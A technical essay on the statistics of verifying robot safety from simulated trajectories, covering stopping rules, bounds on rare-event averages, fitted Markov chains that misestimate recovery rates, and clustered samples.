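Many Bayesian statisticians deny that the stopping rule matters. Suppose Anna planned to record 300 trajectories and saw three crashes, the last on trajectory 300. Ben planned to stop at the third crash, and his record is identical to Anna's. If each trajectory crashes with probability p, the probability of this record is p³(1 − p)²⁹⁷ under either plan.

However, a one-sided 95% upper bound on the crash probability is about 2.6% for Anna and 2.1% for Ben. The bounds differ because each depends on records that the plan could have produced but didn't. A Bayesian objects that neither unobserved records nor the engineer's intentions are evidence about the robot. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian upper bound is about 2.6% in both cases. More generally, a stopping rule that uses only the recorded outcomes multiplies the probability of a record by a factor that doesn't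 depend on the crash probability, so the factor cancels when the engineer calculates the posterior.

The Bayesian calculation does give a guarantee, but only on average over the prior. Suppose the success probabilities of many robots really are distributed according to the prior, and an engineer stops testing each robot whenever they are 95% sure of some claim about it. At least 95% of those claims will be true, whatever the stopping rule.

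For a single robot, the error rate can be much higher. With a uniform prior, an engineer becomes 95% sure that the success probability is above 97% after 98 successes in a row. A robot whose true success probability is exactly 97% succeeds in all of its first 98 trials 5% of the time. If it fails along the way, the engineer can continue testing until the posterior probability reaches 95%, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, this will eventually happen. If the robot's true success probability is slightly below 97%, false approval is no longer certain, but the chance can still be far above 5%.

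The two approaches agree in some cases. If the only possibilities are 97% and 99%, and both are equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian who stops once 95% sure is running Wald's test and has its error rates. The betting strategy that predicts the next success with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) also comes from a uniform prior. With this strategy, a bad prior widens the interval but doesn't affect its coverage.

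The Bayesian answer may be enough for a developer deciding whether to continue a test, if some evidence supports the prior. A regulator also needs a limit on how often unsafe robots pass, because the developer chooses both the prior and when to stop, and has an interest in the result. Wald's test and confidence sequences provide that limit, but a posterior probability does not.

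## Why robustness and resilience need more trajectories than safety

Most of the calculations so far concern a success rate, to which every trajectory contributes one outcome. Dong and colleagues calculate four properties from the same recordings, and only safety works this way. They define the properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In ordinary notation, with P for a probability, E for an expected value and a vertical bar for "given that", the definitions amount to this:

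safety = P(the robot completes the mission without a crash)

robustness = P(the robot completes the mission | it has reached a critical situation)

expected deviation = E(sum of the deviation numbers up to the completion of the mission)

detection = E(time from the start of the noise to the first critical situation)

Resilience falls as the expected deviation rises.

Safety is a plain probability, so every trajectory counts towards the estimate as either safe or unsafe. Robustness is a probability conditional on reaching a critical situation, so trajectories that never reach one don't help estimate it. Expected deviation and detection are averages of totals that accumulate along a trajectory, and one trajectory's total can be hundreds of times as large as another's.

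### The trajectories that count for robustness

Suppose that 30 of 300 trajectories reach a critical situation. Of these, 24 recover and complete the mission, and six crash. No other trajectories crash. Robustness is estimated from only the 30 critical trajectories, as 24/30, or 80%, with an exact 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. Safety is estimated from all 300, as 294/300, or 98%, with an interval from 95.7% to 99.3%. The interval for robustness is almost nine times as wide.

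If a share q of all trajectories reach a critical situation and the true robustness is r, then n trajectories give a standard error of roughly

√(r(1 − r)/(nq))

To estimate a robustness of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the engineer needs about 265 critical trajectories. If 10% of trajectories are critical (q = 10%), that takes about 2,650 trajectories in total.

A better policy makes the recovery rate harder to estimate, because fewer trajectories become critical. If further training halves q to 5%, a sample of 300 contains about 15 critical trajectories, and 12 recoveries among them give an interval from 52% to 96%. Similarly, when an engineer compares noise levels, the estimate of robustness is least certain at low noise, because the robot seldom gets into trouble there.

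This problem is hard to see on a convergence plot. If the engineer counts recoveries directly, nine out of ten trajectories leave the estimated robustness unchanged, so going from 300 to 500 trajectories adds only about 20 new outcomes. The estimate typically changes by 4.6 percentage points over that stretch, and its typical error at 500 is still 5.7 points.

The exact interval is valid even though nobody fixed the number 30 in advance. The robot reaches a critical situation before it recovers or crashes, so the recoveries cannot affect how many trajectories count towards robustness. An engineer can therefore keep sampling until 265 trajectories have reached a critical situation and then calculate an ordinary interval for robustness.

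Restarting the simulator from recorded critical moments, as in importance splitting, yields more outcomes per hour of computing. However, 265 continuations of 30 moments provide less information than 265 separate trajectories, because many of them share a starting point. Inventing new critical situations avoids this repetition but changes the quantity being estimated, because the robot may never reach those situations on its own.

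### When a rare trajectory dominates the average

An expected total has a different weakness. Budde and colleagues show it with an example that amounts to a quantity equal to 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1. The textbook 95% intervals they calculated from samples of 500 contained the true value only about 39% of the time.

As with the robot that crashes once in 1,000 runs, about 61% of samples of 500 miss the rare event. In those samples, the average and standard error are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0. If a sample contains one large value, the average is 2 and the interval runs from about −1.9 to 5.9, which includes the true average of 1. Nearly all samples with a large value give a correct interval, so the coverage is about 100% − 61% = 39%.

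An unseen crash can add at most its own probability to the estimate. An unseen total adds its probability multiplied by its size.

The example is deliberately extreme. Budde and colleagues also tried the textbook interval on 44 cases from a standard collection of verification models, with 1,000 runs per sample and 5,000 samples per case. Average coverage was 94.6%, and the worst was 90.8%. In 10 of the 44 cases, coverage was below 95% by more than chance could explain. When they stopped sampling as soon as the interval was narrow enough, the worst coverage fell to 72.3%.

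The robot's worst missions determine how closely its deviations resemble the extreme example. If the robot gets stuck beside an obstacle and moves back and forth, its deviation grows at every step. If this happens in 1 of 1,000 missions, a sample of 300 trajectories will probably not include a case of it.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound

A sound interval for an average requires a limit on each trajectory's total. If a mission lasts at most 200 steps and each step adds at most 2 to the total deviation, that total cannot exceed 400. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the tolerated error from Okamoto's formula multiplied by the range of possible values. For 300 trajectories and 95% confidence, this is 0.078 × 400, or about 31.

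The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality makes better use of the recorded totals. For every value x, let F(x) be the true probability that a total is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of recorded totals that are at most x. The inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves:

P(the largest gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side is the same as for a single probability, although the statement covers all values of x at once. With 300 trajectories, we can be 95% confident that the true curve is within 0.078 of the recorded one at every x.

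The limits for the average come from the most extreme curves inside this band:

1. For the lower limit, the engineer replaces the largest 7.8% of the recorded totals with the smallest possible value, here 0, and takes the average.
2. For the upper limit, they replace the smallest 7.8% with the largest possible value, here 400, and take the average.

Suppose all 300 missions end at the goal. The total deviation is 4 in 240 of them, 10 in 45 and 40 in 15, so the average is 6.7.

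| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 38.1 |
| DKW | 4.4 | 37.7 |

The DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's interval, before impossible negative values are cut off Hoeffding's, and is at best half as wide. Over their 44 cases, Budde and colleagues found that Hoeffding's interval was on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW interval. Most of the narrowing was at the lower limit, as it is here.

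The upper limit of 37.7 is very cautious. It allows for 7.8% of missions having a deviation of 400, although 300 trajectories would almost certainly have included some such missions. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of missions have a total above the largest one recorded. The DKW band is equally wide everywhere, whereas the real sampling error shrinks towards the ends of the curve, so better bounds exist. Anderson first turned such a band into an interval for an average in 1969. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) prove that one of their bounds has guaranteed coverage and is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. In their simulations, it was substantially tighter for many distributions.

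Instead of averaging, an engineer can also ask a yes-or-no question about each mission, such as whether its deviation exceeds 30. In the example, 15 of 300 missions exceed it. If the engineer chose the threshold beforehand, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of such missions is about 7.6%. A one-sided DKW band gives 12.1%, but it holds even if the engineer chooses the threshold after seeing the data. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) applies an exact version of the one-sided band to the scores of robot policies. The exact band is always tighter than DKW, noticeably so in small samples.

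### Totals without an upper limit

Without a time limit, the deviation has no maximum, so no amount of sampling can produce a sound upper bound on its average. Budde and colleagues give a short proof. If an event with probability τ has a total deviation of v/τ, it adds v to the average. For any sample size, τ can be made so small that the event will almost certainly be absent from the sample, while v can be arbitrarily large.

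Knowing the structure of the system makes it possible to limit the effect of very long runs, but the limit is useless in practice. In a finite Markov chain that always reaches its goal, the probability of very long runs falls so quickly with length that the limit can be calculated from the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest value per step. For a chain with five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05 and a value of at most 1 per step, ensuring that the omitted runs contribute less than 1 to the average means allowing for runs of more than 500 million steps.

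A lower limit is still possible, because deviations cannot be negative and the unseen trajectories can only raise the average. Budde and colleagues set the largest totals to zero, as in the DKW calculation, and average the rest. In their tests, using ten times as many trajectories shrank the gap between this limit and the true value by a factor of 2.6 on average. A standard error would shrink by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2.

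For resilience, this limit shows only that the robot strays by at least 4.4, but a safety case needs an upper limit on how far it strays. To get an upper limit, the engineer has to set a maximum mission time and accept the deviation within that time as the target quantity.

### An expected deviation that can be infinite

The definition of expected deviation has another problem if the robot can crash. As printed, it is the expected total up to the completion of the mission, which a robot that crashes never reaches. According to the *Reward-based properties* section of PRISM's manual, such a total is infinite whenever the probability of reaching the target is less than 1.

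PRISM's developers explain that the infinite average was a choice. It is reasonable when the total measures time, because a run that never reaches its target accumulates time forever. A crashed robot, however, stops moving, and Dong and colleagues assign no deviation value to a crash.

They describe resilience in words as a property of a mission that the robot completes, which suggests an expected value conditional on success. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies this quantity for systems that can miss their goal. It mentions that, for a finite Markov chain, the quantity can be calculated by rescaling the transition probabilities.

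The small chain from the beginning, with the states "clear" and "close", shows how much the wording matters. Its probability of eventual success is 0.9 from clear and 0.75 from close. To condition on success, multiply each transition probability by the success probability of the new state and divide by that of the old one:

clear to goal: 3/5 × 1/0.9 = 2/3
clear to close: 2/5 × 0.75/0.9 = 1/3
close to clear: 5/6 × 0.9/0.75 = 1

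If each visit to the close state counts 1, the expected deviation v when starting from the clear state satisfies v = (1/3) × (1 + v), so v = 0.5. Counting visits until the run ends, at the goal or in a crash, gives 180 visits in 300 trajectories, or 0.6 per trajectory. The formula as printed gives infinity.

Suppose a robot's crash probability is 0.001. There is a 74% chance that 300 trajectories contain no crash. If they contain none, the fitted chain reaches the goal with probability 1, and PRISM returns a finite number that may look stable. The first crash, which occurs on average at trajectory 1,000, makes the estimate infinite, and it stays infinite however many more trajectories are sampled.

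Conditioning on success removes the jump, since a direct average leaves out the crashed trajectory. But it can also make a policy that crashes more often appear more resilient. Suppose two policies each complete 240 of 300 missions with a deviation of 4 and get into serious trouble in the other 60. One recovers in all 60, with a deviation of 20, so its average is 7.2. The other crashes in all 60, so its average over completed missions is only 4. The expected deviation given success therefore means little without the safety estimate.

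Detection has the same problem if the robot does not always reach a critical situation. Under its literal definition, the expected time is then infinite. If the engineer conditions on reaching a critical situation, detection depends on the same 30 trajectories as robustness in the earlier example.

### Four properties from one sample

Even if each of the four intervals has 95% coverage, they may miss in different samples, so at least one of them could be wrong in up to 20% of samples.

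If each interval came from its own trajectories, the errors would be independent, and the engineer could multiply the intervals' probabilities of being correct. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) does this for bounds on several policies, each calculated from different random samples. Four 95% intervals would then all be correct 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. When all four intervals come from the same set of trajectories, their errors depend on each other to an unknown degree. For example, an unlucky run of crashes lowers the estimates of both safety and robustness. The engineer can then only be sure that the chance of at least one interval being wrong is no more than the sum of the four error chances.

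Allowing each interval an error of 1.25% keeps that sum at 5%, but takes 38% more trajectories with Okamoto's formula. For intervals based on the normal distribution, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.50, which makes the intervals 27% wider. Keeping their original width takes 62% more trajectories. The exact interval for 24 recoveries out of 30 widens from 61–92% to about 56–94%.

The intervals widen slowly as the number of statements grows. Four properties at five noise levels require 20 intervals, each 54% wider than a single interval would be. The allowed chance of error doesn't have to be divided equally among the statements. With four properties, the engineer could allow 3.5% for robustness, the least certain estimate, and 0.5% for each of the other three. The robustness interval would then be only about 8% wider.

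A pass-or-fail decision can need fewer trajectories. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* shows that if a tester approves a policy only when a 95% bound on its performance meets the requirement, an inadequate policy passes at most 5% of the time. If a robot must pass such a test for each of four requirements, the chance of wrongly approving it is still at most 5%, because a robot that falls short on any requirement would have to pass the test for that one. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) states the general rule that the chance of wrongly accepting a combination of properties is the largest of the individual error chances.

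Wrong rejections do accumulate. The same overview gives their combined chance as the smallest of the individual tests' chances, which cannot be right. If four independent tests each reject an adequate robot 5% of the time, at least one of them does so about 19% of the time. *BioMETA* (2020), which searches for parameters that make a biochemical model meet several specifications, uses a sequential test that limits the chance of at least one error in either direction.

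## Estimating through a Markov chain fitted to the trajectories

Dong and colleagues calculated all four of their properties from the Markov chain fitted to the robot's moves between risk levels, instead of counting missions. Using the chain normally makes no difference to the safety estimate, but it can make the robustness estimate converge to a wrong value, however many trajectories the engineer records.

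### Many transitions, but few from the riskiest state

Let N(i) be the number of recorded moves out of state i, and N(i, j) the number of those that went to state j. Staying at the same risk level for another step also counts as a move. The estimated transition probability is

p̂(i, j) = N(i, j) / N(i)

The fitted probabilities make the recorded moves as likely as possible. The sample size, N(i), can differ enormously from one state to another.

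Suppose that 300 missions take 100 steps each on average, for a total of 30,000 moves. If only 30 missions reach the critical level and they spend two steps there on average, then only 60 moves start at that level. If six of those 60 moves end in a crash, the estimated crash probability at the critical level is 10% per step, with an exact 95% interval from 3.8% to 20.5%. The other 29,940 moves do not narrow this interval.

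The same imbalance appears in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a study of an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates the plane's position from camera images, and the study models its mistakes by counting how it classified 11,108 test images with known positions. In 4,084 images the plane was on the centre line, and the network recognised this 84% of the time, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Only 398 images came from the leftmost position, where a mistake is especially dangerous because one more move to the left takes the plane off the taxiway. The network mistook 38% of these for the centre line, with a standard error of 2.4 points, four times the standard error for the centre-line images.

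### How uncertain transitions make an uncertain result

The published method that Dong and colleagues could have used for a confidence interval comes from Calinescu, Ghezzi and Johnson (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*. A program for it followed a year later, which Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, describe. According to ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools, FACT works in four steps:

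1. It derives an algebraic formula for the property, with the unknown transition probabilities as variables.
2. It calculates confidence intervals for these probabilities that hold simultaneously.
3. It finds the smallest and largest values that the formula can take within the intervals.
4. It tries other combinations of intervals that might give a narrower result.

The small chain from the beginning, with the states "clear" and "close", shows what this involves. Let a be the probability of moving from clear to close, which is 2/5 on the basis of 450 departures, and b the probability of crashing from close, which is 1/6 on the basis of 180 departures. The equations for that chain give

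crash probability = ab / (1 − a + ab)

which is 10% here. For 95% confidence in the result, each of the two intervals needs 97.5%. They run from 34.8% to 45.2% for a and from 10.4% to 22.9% for b. The crash probability rises with both, so its interval runs from 5.3% (both at their lower limits) to 15.9% (both at their upper limits). Directly counting 30 crashes in 300 trajectories gives a textbook interval from 6.6% to 13.4%. The interval from the chain is over 50% wider because it allows for both probabilities being as bad as possible at once, which is unlikely.

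Adding variances avoids this. Near the estimates, the crash probability changes by 0.375 points for each point of change in a, and by 0.54 points for each point in b. The standard errors of a and b are 2.3 and 2.8 points, so they contribute 0.87 and 1.50 points. The combined standard error is √(0.87² + 1.50²) ≈ 1.73 points, the same as that of the plain count. The derivation below shows why the two agree.

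An algebraic formula can become huge. With FACT, Păsăreanu and colleagues could analyze no more than four steps of taxiing within two hours, whereas PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps with fixed probabilities. An interval Markov chain needs no formula, because it stores a range for every transition probability and a program searches for the smallest and largest probability of the property among all chains within those ranges. With five risk levels, there are up to 20 transitions out of the four levels short of a crash, so each interval has to be about 54% wider for all 20 to hold simultaneously.

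Meggendorfer and colleagues use the structure of the chain to reduce the number of samples needed. A state with one possible successor needs no interval, and a state with two needs only one, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. Transitions that cannot affect the answer, such as those between states from which the goal is certain to be reached, need no interval either. In their experiments, leaving out these intervals and tightening the remaining ones reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

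They also warn that accurate transition probabilities do not guarantee an accurate result. If a robot finishes its mission with probability 0.001 per step and crashes with probability 0.001 per step, it crashes in half of its missions. If the crash probability per step is really 0.002, it crashes in two thirds of them. An error of 0.1 percentage points in one transition probability therefore causes an error of about 17 percentage points in the estimated share of missions that end in a crash.

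Simulating the fitted model more often does not reduce this kind of error. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (Belzner and Gabor, 2017) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that follows ten-move plans among obstacles. Each move can fail, and the agent estimates the failure probability from ten observations. It should accept a plan only if it is 95% confident that at least 90% of attempts would hit fewer than three obstacles. When the agent simulated its plans with the estimated failure probability, it accepted bad plans more often than the 5% limit allowed. When Belzner and Gabor instead drew a new failure probability for each simulation from the range of values consistent with the ten observations, the agent kept within the limit. This is a toy example, but solving a fitted chain exactly and treating the result as free of error is the same mistake.

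### Testing where it reduces the error most

In the clear–close example, three quarters of the variance comes from b. If the engineer can start the robot close to an obstacle, 180 extra departures from there reduce the standard error from 1.73 to 1.37 points. The same number from clear reduces it only to 1.67. To reach 1.37 by counting, the engineer would need 180 more complete missions. These short tests are a good substitute only if the starting positions resemble those the robot reaches on its own.

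*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) automates this choice for software built from components that an engineer can test separately. Its method, VERACITY, starts with FACT's confidence interval. If the interval includes the required value, VERACITY chooses which components to test next, based on how strongly each affects the result and how much its tests cost. It then runs the tests and recalculates the interval. For example, if a web server must handle at least 92% of requests successfully, a 99% confidence interval from 76% to 98% includes the required value, so more tests are needed. Recalculating the interval until it excludes the required value also requires the protection against repeated looks described earlier.

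VERACITY's main example is a system that monitors patients at home and calls three outside services, for medical analysis, medication and alarms. An engineer can call each service thousands of times without involving a patient. A robot controlled by a single neural network has no such separate parts, so VERACITY suits it less well.

### Why the fitted chain repeats the plain count

For safety, the fitted chain gives the same estimate as counting outcomes if all n trajectories start in the same state and the engineer records each one until it reaches a final state, such as the goal or a crash.

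In such a recording, the robot leaves every state that isn't final as often as it enters it, if the start of a trajectory counts as an entry. For each such state i,

N(i) = (n if i is the starting state, otherwise 0) + the sum over all states k of N(k, i)

By definition, N(k, i) = N(k) × p̂(k, i). Substituting this, dividing by n and writing V(i) for N(i)/n, the average number of visits per trajectory, gives

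V(i) = (1 if i is the starting state, otherwise 0) + the sum over k of V(k) × p̂(k, i)

The expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain satisfy exactly the same equations. These have only one solution, because every recorded state leads to some final state. The fitted chain therefore visits each state as often, on average, as the recorded trajectories did. Its probability of ending in a final state f is

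the sum over k of V(k) × p̂(k, f) = the sum over k of N(k, f)/n

Every trajectory that ends in f enters it exactly once, so this is the share of recorded trajectories that ended in f.

The derivation does not assume that the real system is Markov. Even if the robot's next move depended on its entire history, the fitted chain would reproduce its recorded success rate exactly. The chain also adds no precision, so 300 trajectories give the same sampling error with or without it. The equality also holds for any total that adds a fixed number for each visit to a state, so the chain's expected total deviation over a run equals the average in the recordings.

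The conditions are easy to violate by accident. If the engineer cuts off a run after 1,000 steps, the run enters its last state but never leaves it. Adding "timed out" as a final state supplies the missing departure. If the trajectories start at different risk levels, the chain must start at each level as often as they did. Dong and colleagues always start their chain at negligible risk.

### A mission clock with its own probabilities

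The chain that Dong and colleagues built also differs in having no goal state, because its states describe only the distance to obstacles. They combined it with a second chain that ends the mission with probability 1/L at every step, where L is the expected mission length obtained from the test data. A mission counts as completed if the second chain ends it before the robot crashes. They use the same L for every risk level, so the chance of finishing at any given step doesn't depend on where the robot is or how long it has been driving.

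This breaks the equality. Suppose 150 missions reach the goal after 100 steps, another 150 crash after 50 steps, and all states short of a crash are in one risk level. The recordings contain 22,500 steps and 150 crashes, so the crash probability is 1/150 per step. The observed safety is 50%, but the model gives 60% with L = 100, the length of a completed mission, and 67% with L = 75, the average length of all missions. Recording more missions of the same kind changes neither estimate.

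The model overestimates the probability of success here because its missions succeed more often per step than the recorded ones did. The recordings contain one success for every 150 steps, and L = 150 would give 49.8%. The discrepancy is smaller when crashes are rarer. If 270 missions reach the goal and 30 crash, with the same lengths as before, the model gives 90.5% or 90.9% instead of 90%.

The clock can distort estimates of other properties even when the safety estimate is nearly right, because it makes mission lengths vary widely. For example, suppose a robot always drives 50 steps in the open and then 50 steps between obstacles. In the fitted chain, it leaves the open area with probability 1/50 per step, while the clock ends the mission with probability 1/100 per step. About a third of the modelled missions therefore end before the robot meets an obstacle, although no real mission does.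 This alone would make an estimate of how often or how soon the robot gets into trouble wrong.

### A recovery rate that is wrong at every sample size

Even with complete trajectories and no separate clock, the equality covers only where trajectories end and how often they visit each state on average. Robustness also depends on the order of events. Let N stand for negligible risk and B for a critical situation, and suppose that a robot produces only two kinds of trajectory, each half of the time:

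- N, B, N, goal
- N, crash

The true safety is 50%. The true robustness is 100%, since every trajectory that reaches B goes on to the goal.

In 300 trajectories, 150 of each kind, there are 450 departures from N. Of these, 150 lead to B, 150 to the goal and 150 to a crash, so the fitted chain gives each a probability of 1/3. All 150 departures from B lead back to N. Let s be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from N:

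s = 1/3 + (1/3) × s

The solution is s = 1/2, so the chain estimates safety correctly. But B always leads to N, and from N the chain reaches the goal half of the time, so its recovery rate after B is also 50%. The chain also gives a probability of 1/3 that the robot ever reaches B, when the true probability is 1/2.

Sampling more trajectories doesn't help. If k of n trajectories are of the first kind, the fitted chain gives k/n for both safety and recovery. A convergence plot for robustness would settle at 50%, and a confidence interval calculated from the chain would narrow around that value, from about 44%–56% with 300 trajectories to 49.4%–50.6% with 30,000. In a direct count, all 150 critical trajectories recovered, which gives an exact confidence interval of 97.6% to 100%.

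The fitted chain can also make the robot look safer than it is. If the two kinds of trajectory are "N, B, N, crash" and "N, goal", the chain still gives a recovery rate of 50%, even though the robot never recovers.

The chain fails because it uses the same probabilities for N before and after B. An engineer can check for this by splitting the departures from N according to what came before. Here, the robot never goes directly to the goal from its first N, and always does so from its second. Treating "N before any critical situation" and "N after one" as separate states solves the problem. More generally, if every state records whether the robot has already been in a critical situation, the chain's robustness equals the directly counted recovery rate, by the same balance of entries and departures. The engineer can then get the same number by counting, without fitting a chain.

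Real systems can behave like this for many reasons. A robot two metres from an obstacle may be driving towards it or away from it, and Dong and colleagues' risk levels do not distinguish the two. The taxiing model has a similar weakness. It gives the network a 38% chance of mistakenly detecting the centre line from the outermost position on the left, independently at each step, so the probability of two such mistakes in a row is about 15%. If glare causes the mistakes and lasts for several images, the probability of two in a row could be close to 38%.

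Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address one part of this problem for a car that brakes automatically. The chance that the car's camera system detects an obstacle varies with distance, even within a single state of the model. They estimate this variation with a fitted curve and widen the interval for each transition to cover it. In their experiments, the resulting safety estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler models.

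Language-model agents are especially likely to break the Markov assumption, because the model usually chooses each action with much of the earlier transcript as input. For example, an agent's first tool call might produce an error in each of 100 tasks. In 50 of them, the second attempt works and the agent finishes. In the other 50, the tool is unavailable and the agent gives up after ten errors. A chain fitted to these runs with the states "error", "done" and "gave up" correctly gives a success rate of 50%, but it also gives a 50% chance of success after the fifth error, when the real chance is zero. A developer who used the chain to decide when to stop the agent would waste computation on retries that could not succeed.

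### Transitions that never occurred

If the robot never moved directly from one state to another in the recordings, the fitted chain gives that move a probability of zero. If the mission has a time limit, we can easily bound the possible error. Suppose 30,000 moves start in the open and none of them leads directly to a crash. By the rule of three, the probability of such a crash is at most about 0.01% per move, so over a mission of 100 steps it adds at most about 1 percentage point to the crash probability.

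Without a time limit, no such bound exists. A robot that patrols a building indefinitely may have made a million recorded moves without a crash, so the chain fitted to them gives a 0% chance of ever crashing. But if the true crash probability is one in a billion per move, the robot is certain to crash eventually. A million moves are too few to distinguish one in a billion from zero, so either answer could be correct.

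To get a guarantee, the engineer has to assume a smallest probability, p_min, that any possible transition can have. A transition that is missing from 299 departures can then be ruled out with 95% confidence if p_min is 1%. In the earlier example with 60 departures from the critical level, the engineer can rule out only transitions with a probability of 4.9% or more. Getting to 299 departures would take about 1,500 missions instead of 300. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a version that covers all successors of a state at once. When the lower limits for the successors already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another one. (Their text compares the sum with p_min itself, evidently a slip.)

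The designer of a communication protocol that makes random choices may know p_min, the smallest transition probability. For a robot among people and furniture, there is usually no reason to believe that a smallest probability exists. Păsăreanu and colleagues left unobserved transitions out when they calculated their confidence intervals. For example, when a plane was in the outermost left position, the network never placed it on the right of the centre line in 398 images, but the probability of this mistake could still be as high as 0.75%. They suggest that formal proofs about the network could rule such mistakes out, which would be better than assuming that they cannot happen. Interval chains also require a decision about unobserved transitions, because the algorithms that Cleaveland and colleagues use require each transition either to be impossible or to have a probability with a lower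 limit above zero.

### Learned chains compared with counting

Wang and colleagues compared direct counting with two algorithms that learn a chain's states as well as its probabilities, and found direct counting significantly more accurate. They used six systems from PRISM's benchmark collection and some randomly generated chains. One algorithm repeatedly merges states whose recorded futures look similar, and the other searches for good groupings by a process modelled on natural selection.

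The second algorithm was usually more accurate than the first, particularly when both had 20 or 30 minutes. For some systems, however, the estimates kept fluctuating as the data grew. Wang and colleagues point out that a user would then not know which result to trust, or whether the recordings were sufficient.

Some of the failures had identifiable causes. For one system, the property was so rare that no recorded run satisfied it, so the learned chains gave a probability of zero, as counting would. In a protocol for electing a leader among computers, the true probability of success jumps as the number of permitted rounds increases. The learned chains gave a smooth curve that was far off for three, four and five rounds, while counting agreed with the true values. The chains may have merged different rounds into one state, which does not record how many rounds have passed, as in the mission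 clock example. For a third system, a protocol with dozens of variables, learning took more than a day until the recordings were simplified by hand.

A later method, from *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), tries to choose the states according to the property. It starts with a very coarse chain. If the chain violates the requirement, a statistical test checks whether the real system does too. If the real system doesn't, the method splits states to remove the false alarm and learns a new chain. When the chain meets the requirement, the method stops and returns the chain for further checking, because the result depends on the chain being correct. Since the statistical test runs only when the chain violates the requirement, it can detect chains that are too pessimistic but not ones that are too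 optimistic, which are the greater danger in a safety argument.

*Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how long a single recording must be to learn a chain from it. The length depends on the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state and on its spectral gap. If the rarest state takes up 0.1% of the time, a recording of 10,000 steps contains only about ten visits to it. The spectral gap measures how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the chain is. When that effect fades slowly, the chain can spend most of the recording in one region. The bounds assume that the system is a Markov chain with known states, so they do not cover errors like the one in the N–B example.

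### When a fitted chain is worth having

If the system really is Markov, the chain can give a more precise estimate because it can use all visits to a state, whatever came before. Suppose that 30 of 300 trajectories reach B, that B always leads back to N, and that half of all trajectories succeed. Counting only the 30 critical trajectories gives the recovery rate with a standard error of 9.1 points. Using all 300 in the chain reduces it to 2.9 points. This gain depends on the system behaving the same way in N before and after B, the assumption that produced the wrong answer above. The gain is negligible in the clear–close example, where the standard error for the probability of crashing after getting close is 3.8 points with the chain and 4.0 with counting.

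A stronger reason is that the engineer cannot restart the system. Wang and colleagues studied a water-purification plant with about 50 sensors and learned chains for three of them from a long recording. On 7,000 readings from another day, the chains gave the actual next reading an average probability of at least 97%. Such high probabilities are easy to reach here because the readings change slowly, so "no change" is usually a good prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the chains would estimate the probability of a rare accident.

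A chain can also predict the effect of a change before the whole system is tested. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images the taxiing network is likely to get wrong and has the system take another picture. They recounted the network's mistakes on the 9,125 images that passed and solved the chain again. In the outermost left position, the share of images that the network mistook for the centre line fell from 38% to 32%, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway also fell. Estimating that probability by counting failures would have required new runs of the complete system. Some complete runs are still needed to test the prediction, because lasting glare could make the check fail on several images in a row.

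## How many independent trajectories a sample contains

Suppose an engineer records 30 trajectories in each of ten mazes. Some mazes have narrower corridors, so a robot that has crashed in one maze is more likely to crash there again than elsewhere. Later trajectories in a maze therefore add less information than earlier ones, and an interval calculated as if all 300 were independent may be far too narrow.

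Trajectories can also share an agent's task, a simulator's random seed or a trained policy. The effect on the sample depends on how similar the outcomes are within a group.

### Intraclass correlation

Outcomes in the mazes vary for two reasons. The robot's success rate differs between mazes, with variance B, and outcomes differ between runs in the same maze, with average variance W. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

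r = B / (B + W)

If every maze is equally difficult, r is 0. If some mazes always lead to success and the rest always lead to a crash, r is 1.

Let there be g groups of m trajectories each, so that n = gm, and let s² be the total variance of one outcome. The differences between mazes average out over only g mazes, while the differences between runs average out over all n trajectories. The variance of the overall average is therefore

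B/g + W/n = (s²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

For independent trajectories it would be s²/n. The sample is thus as precise as a smaller number of independent trajectories, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

*Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart-cell experiments, applies the formula to 20 cells from each of 10 rats. With r = 0.5, the 200 cells give as much information as about 19 independent ones. In the earlier example of a simulator that restarts its random numbers every 100 trajectories, 500 trajectories form 100 groups of five identical copies, so r is 1 and they give only as much information as 100 independent trajectories.

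Even a tiny correlation matters in large groups. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, with r = 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, the standard error is about 3.3 times as large as for independent observations.

### Three hundred trajectories in ten mazes

Let the robot's overall success rate be 0.9 and r = 0.2. This is roughly the correlation if the robot succeeds 97% of the time in four out of five mazes and 63% of the time in the fifth. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.2, so the example is at the upper end of that range. The effective sample size is

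300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300/6.8 ≈ 44

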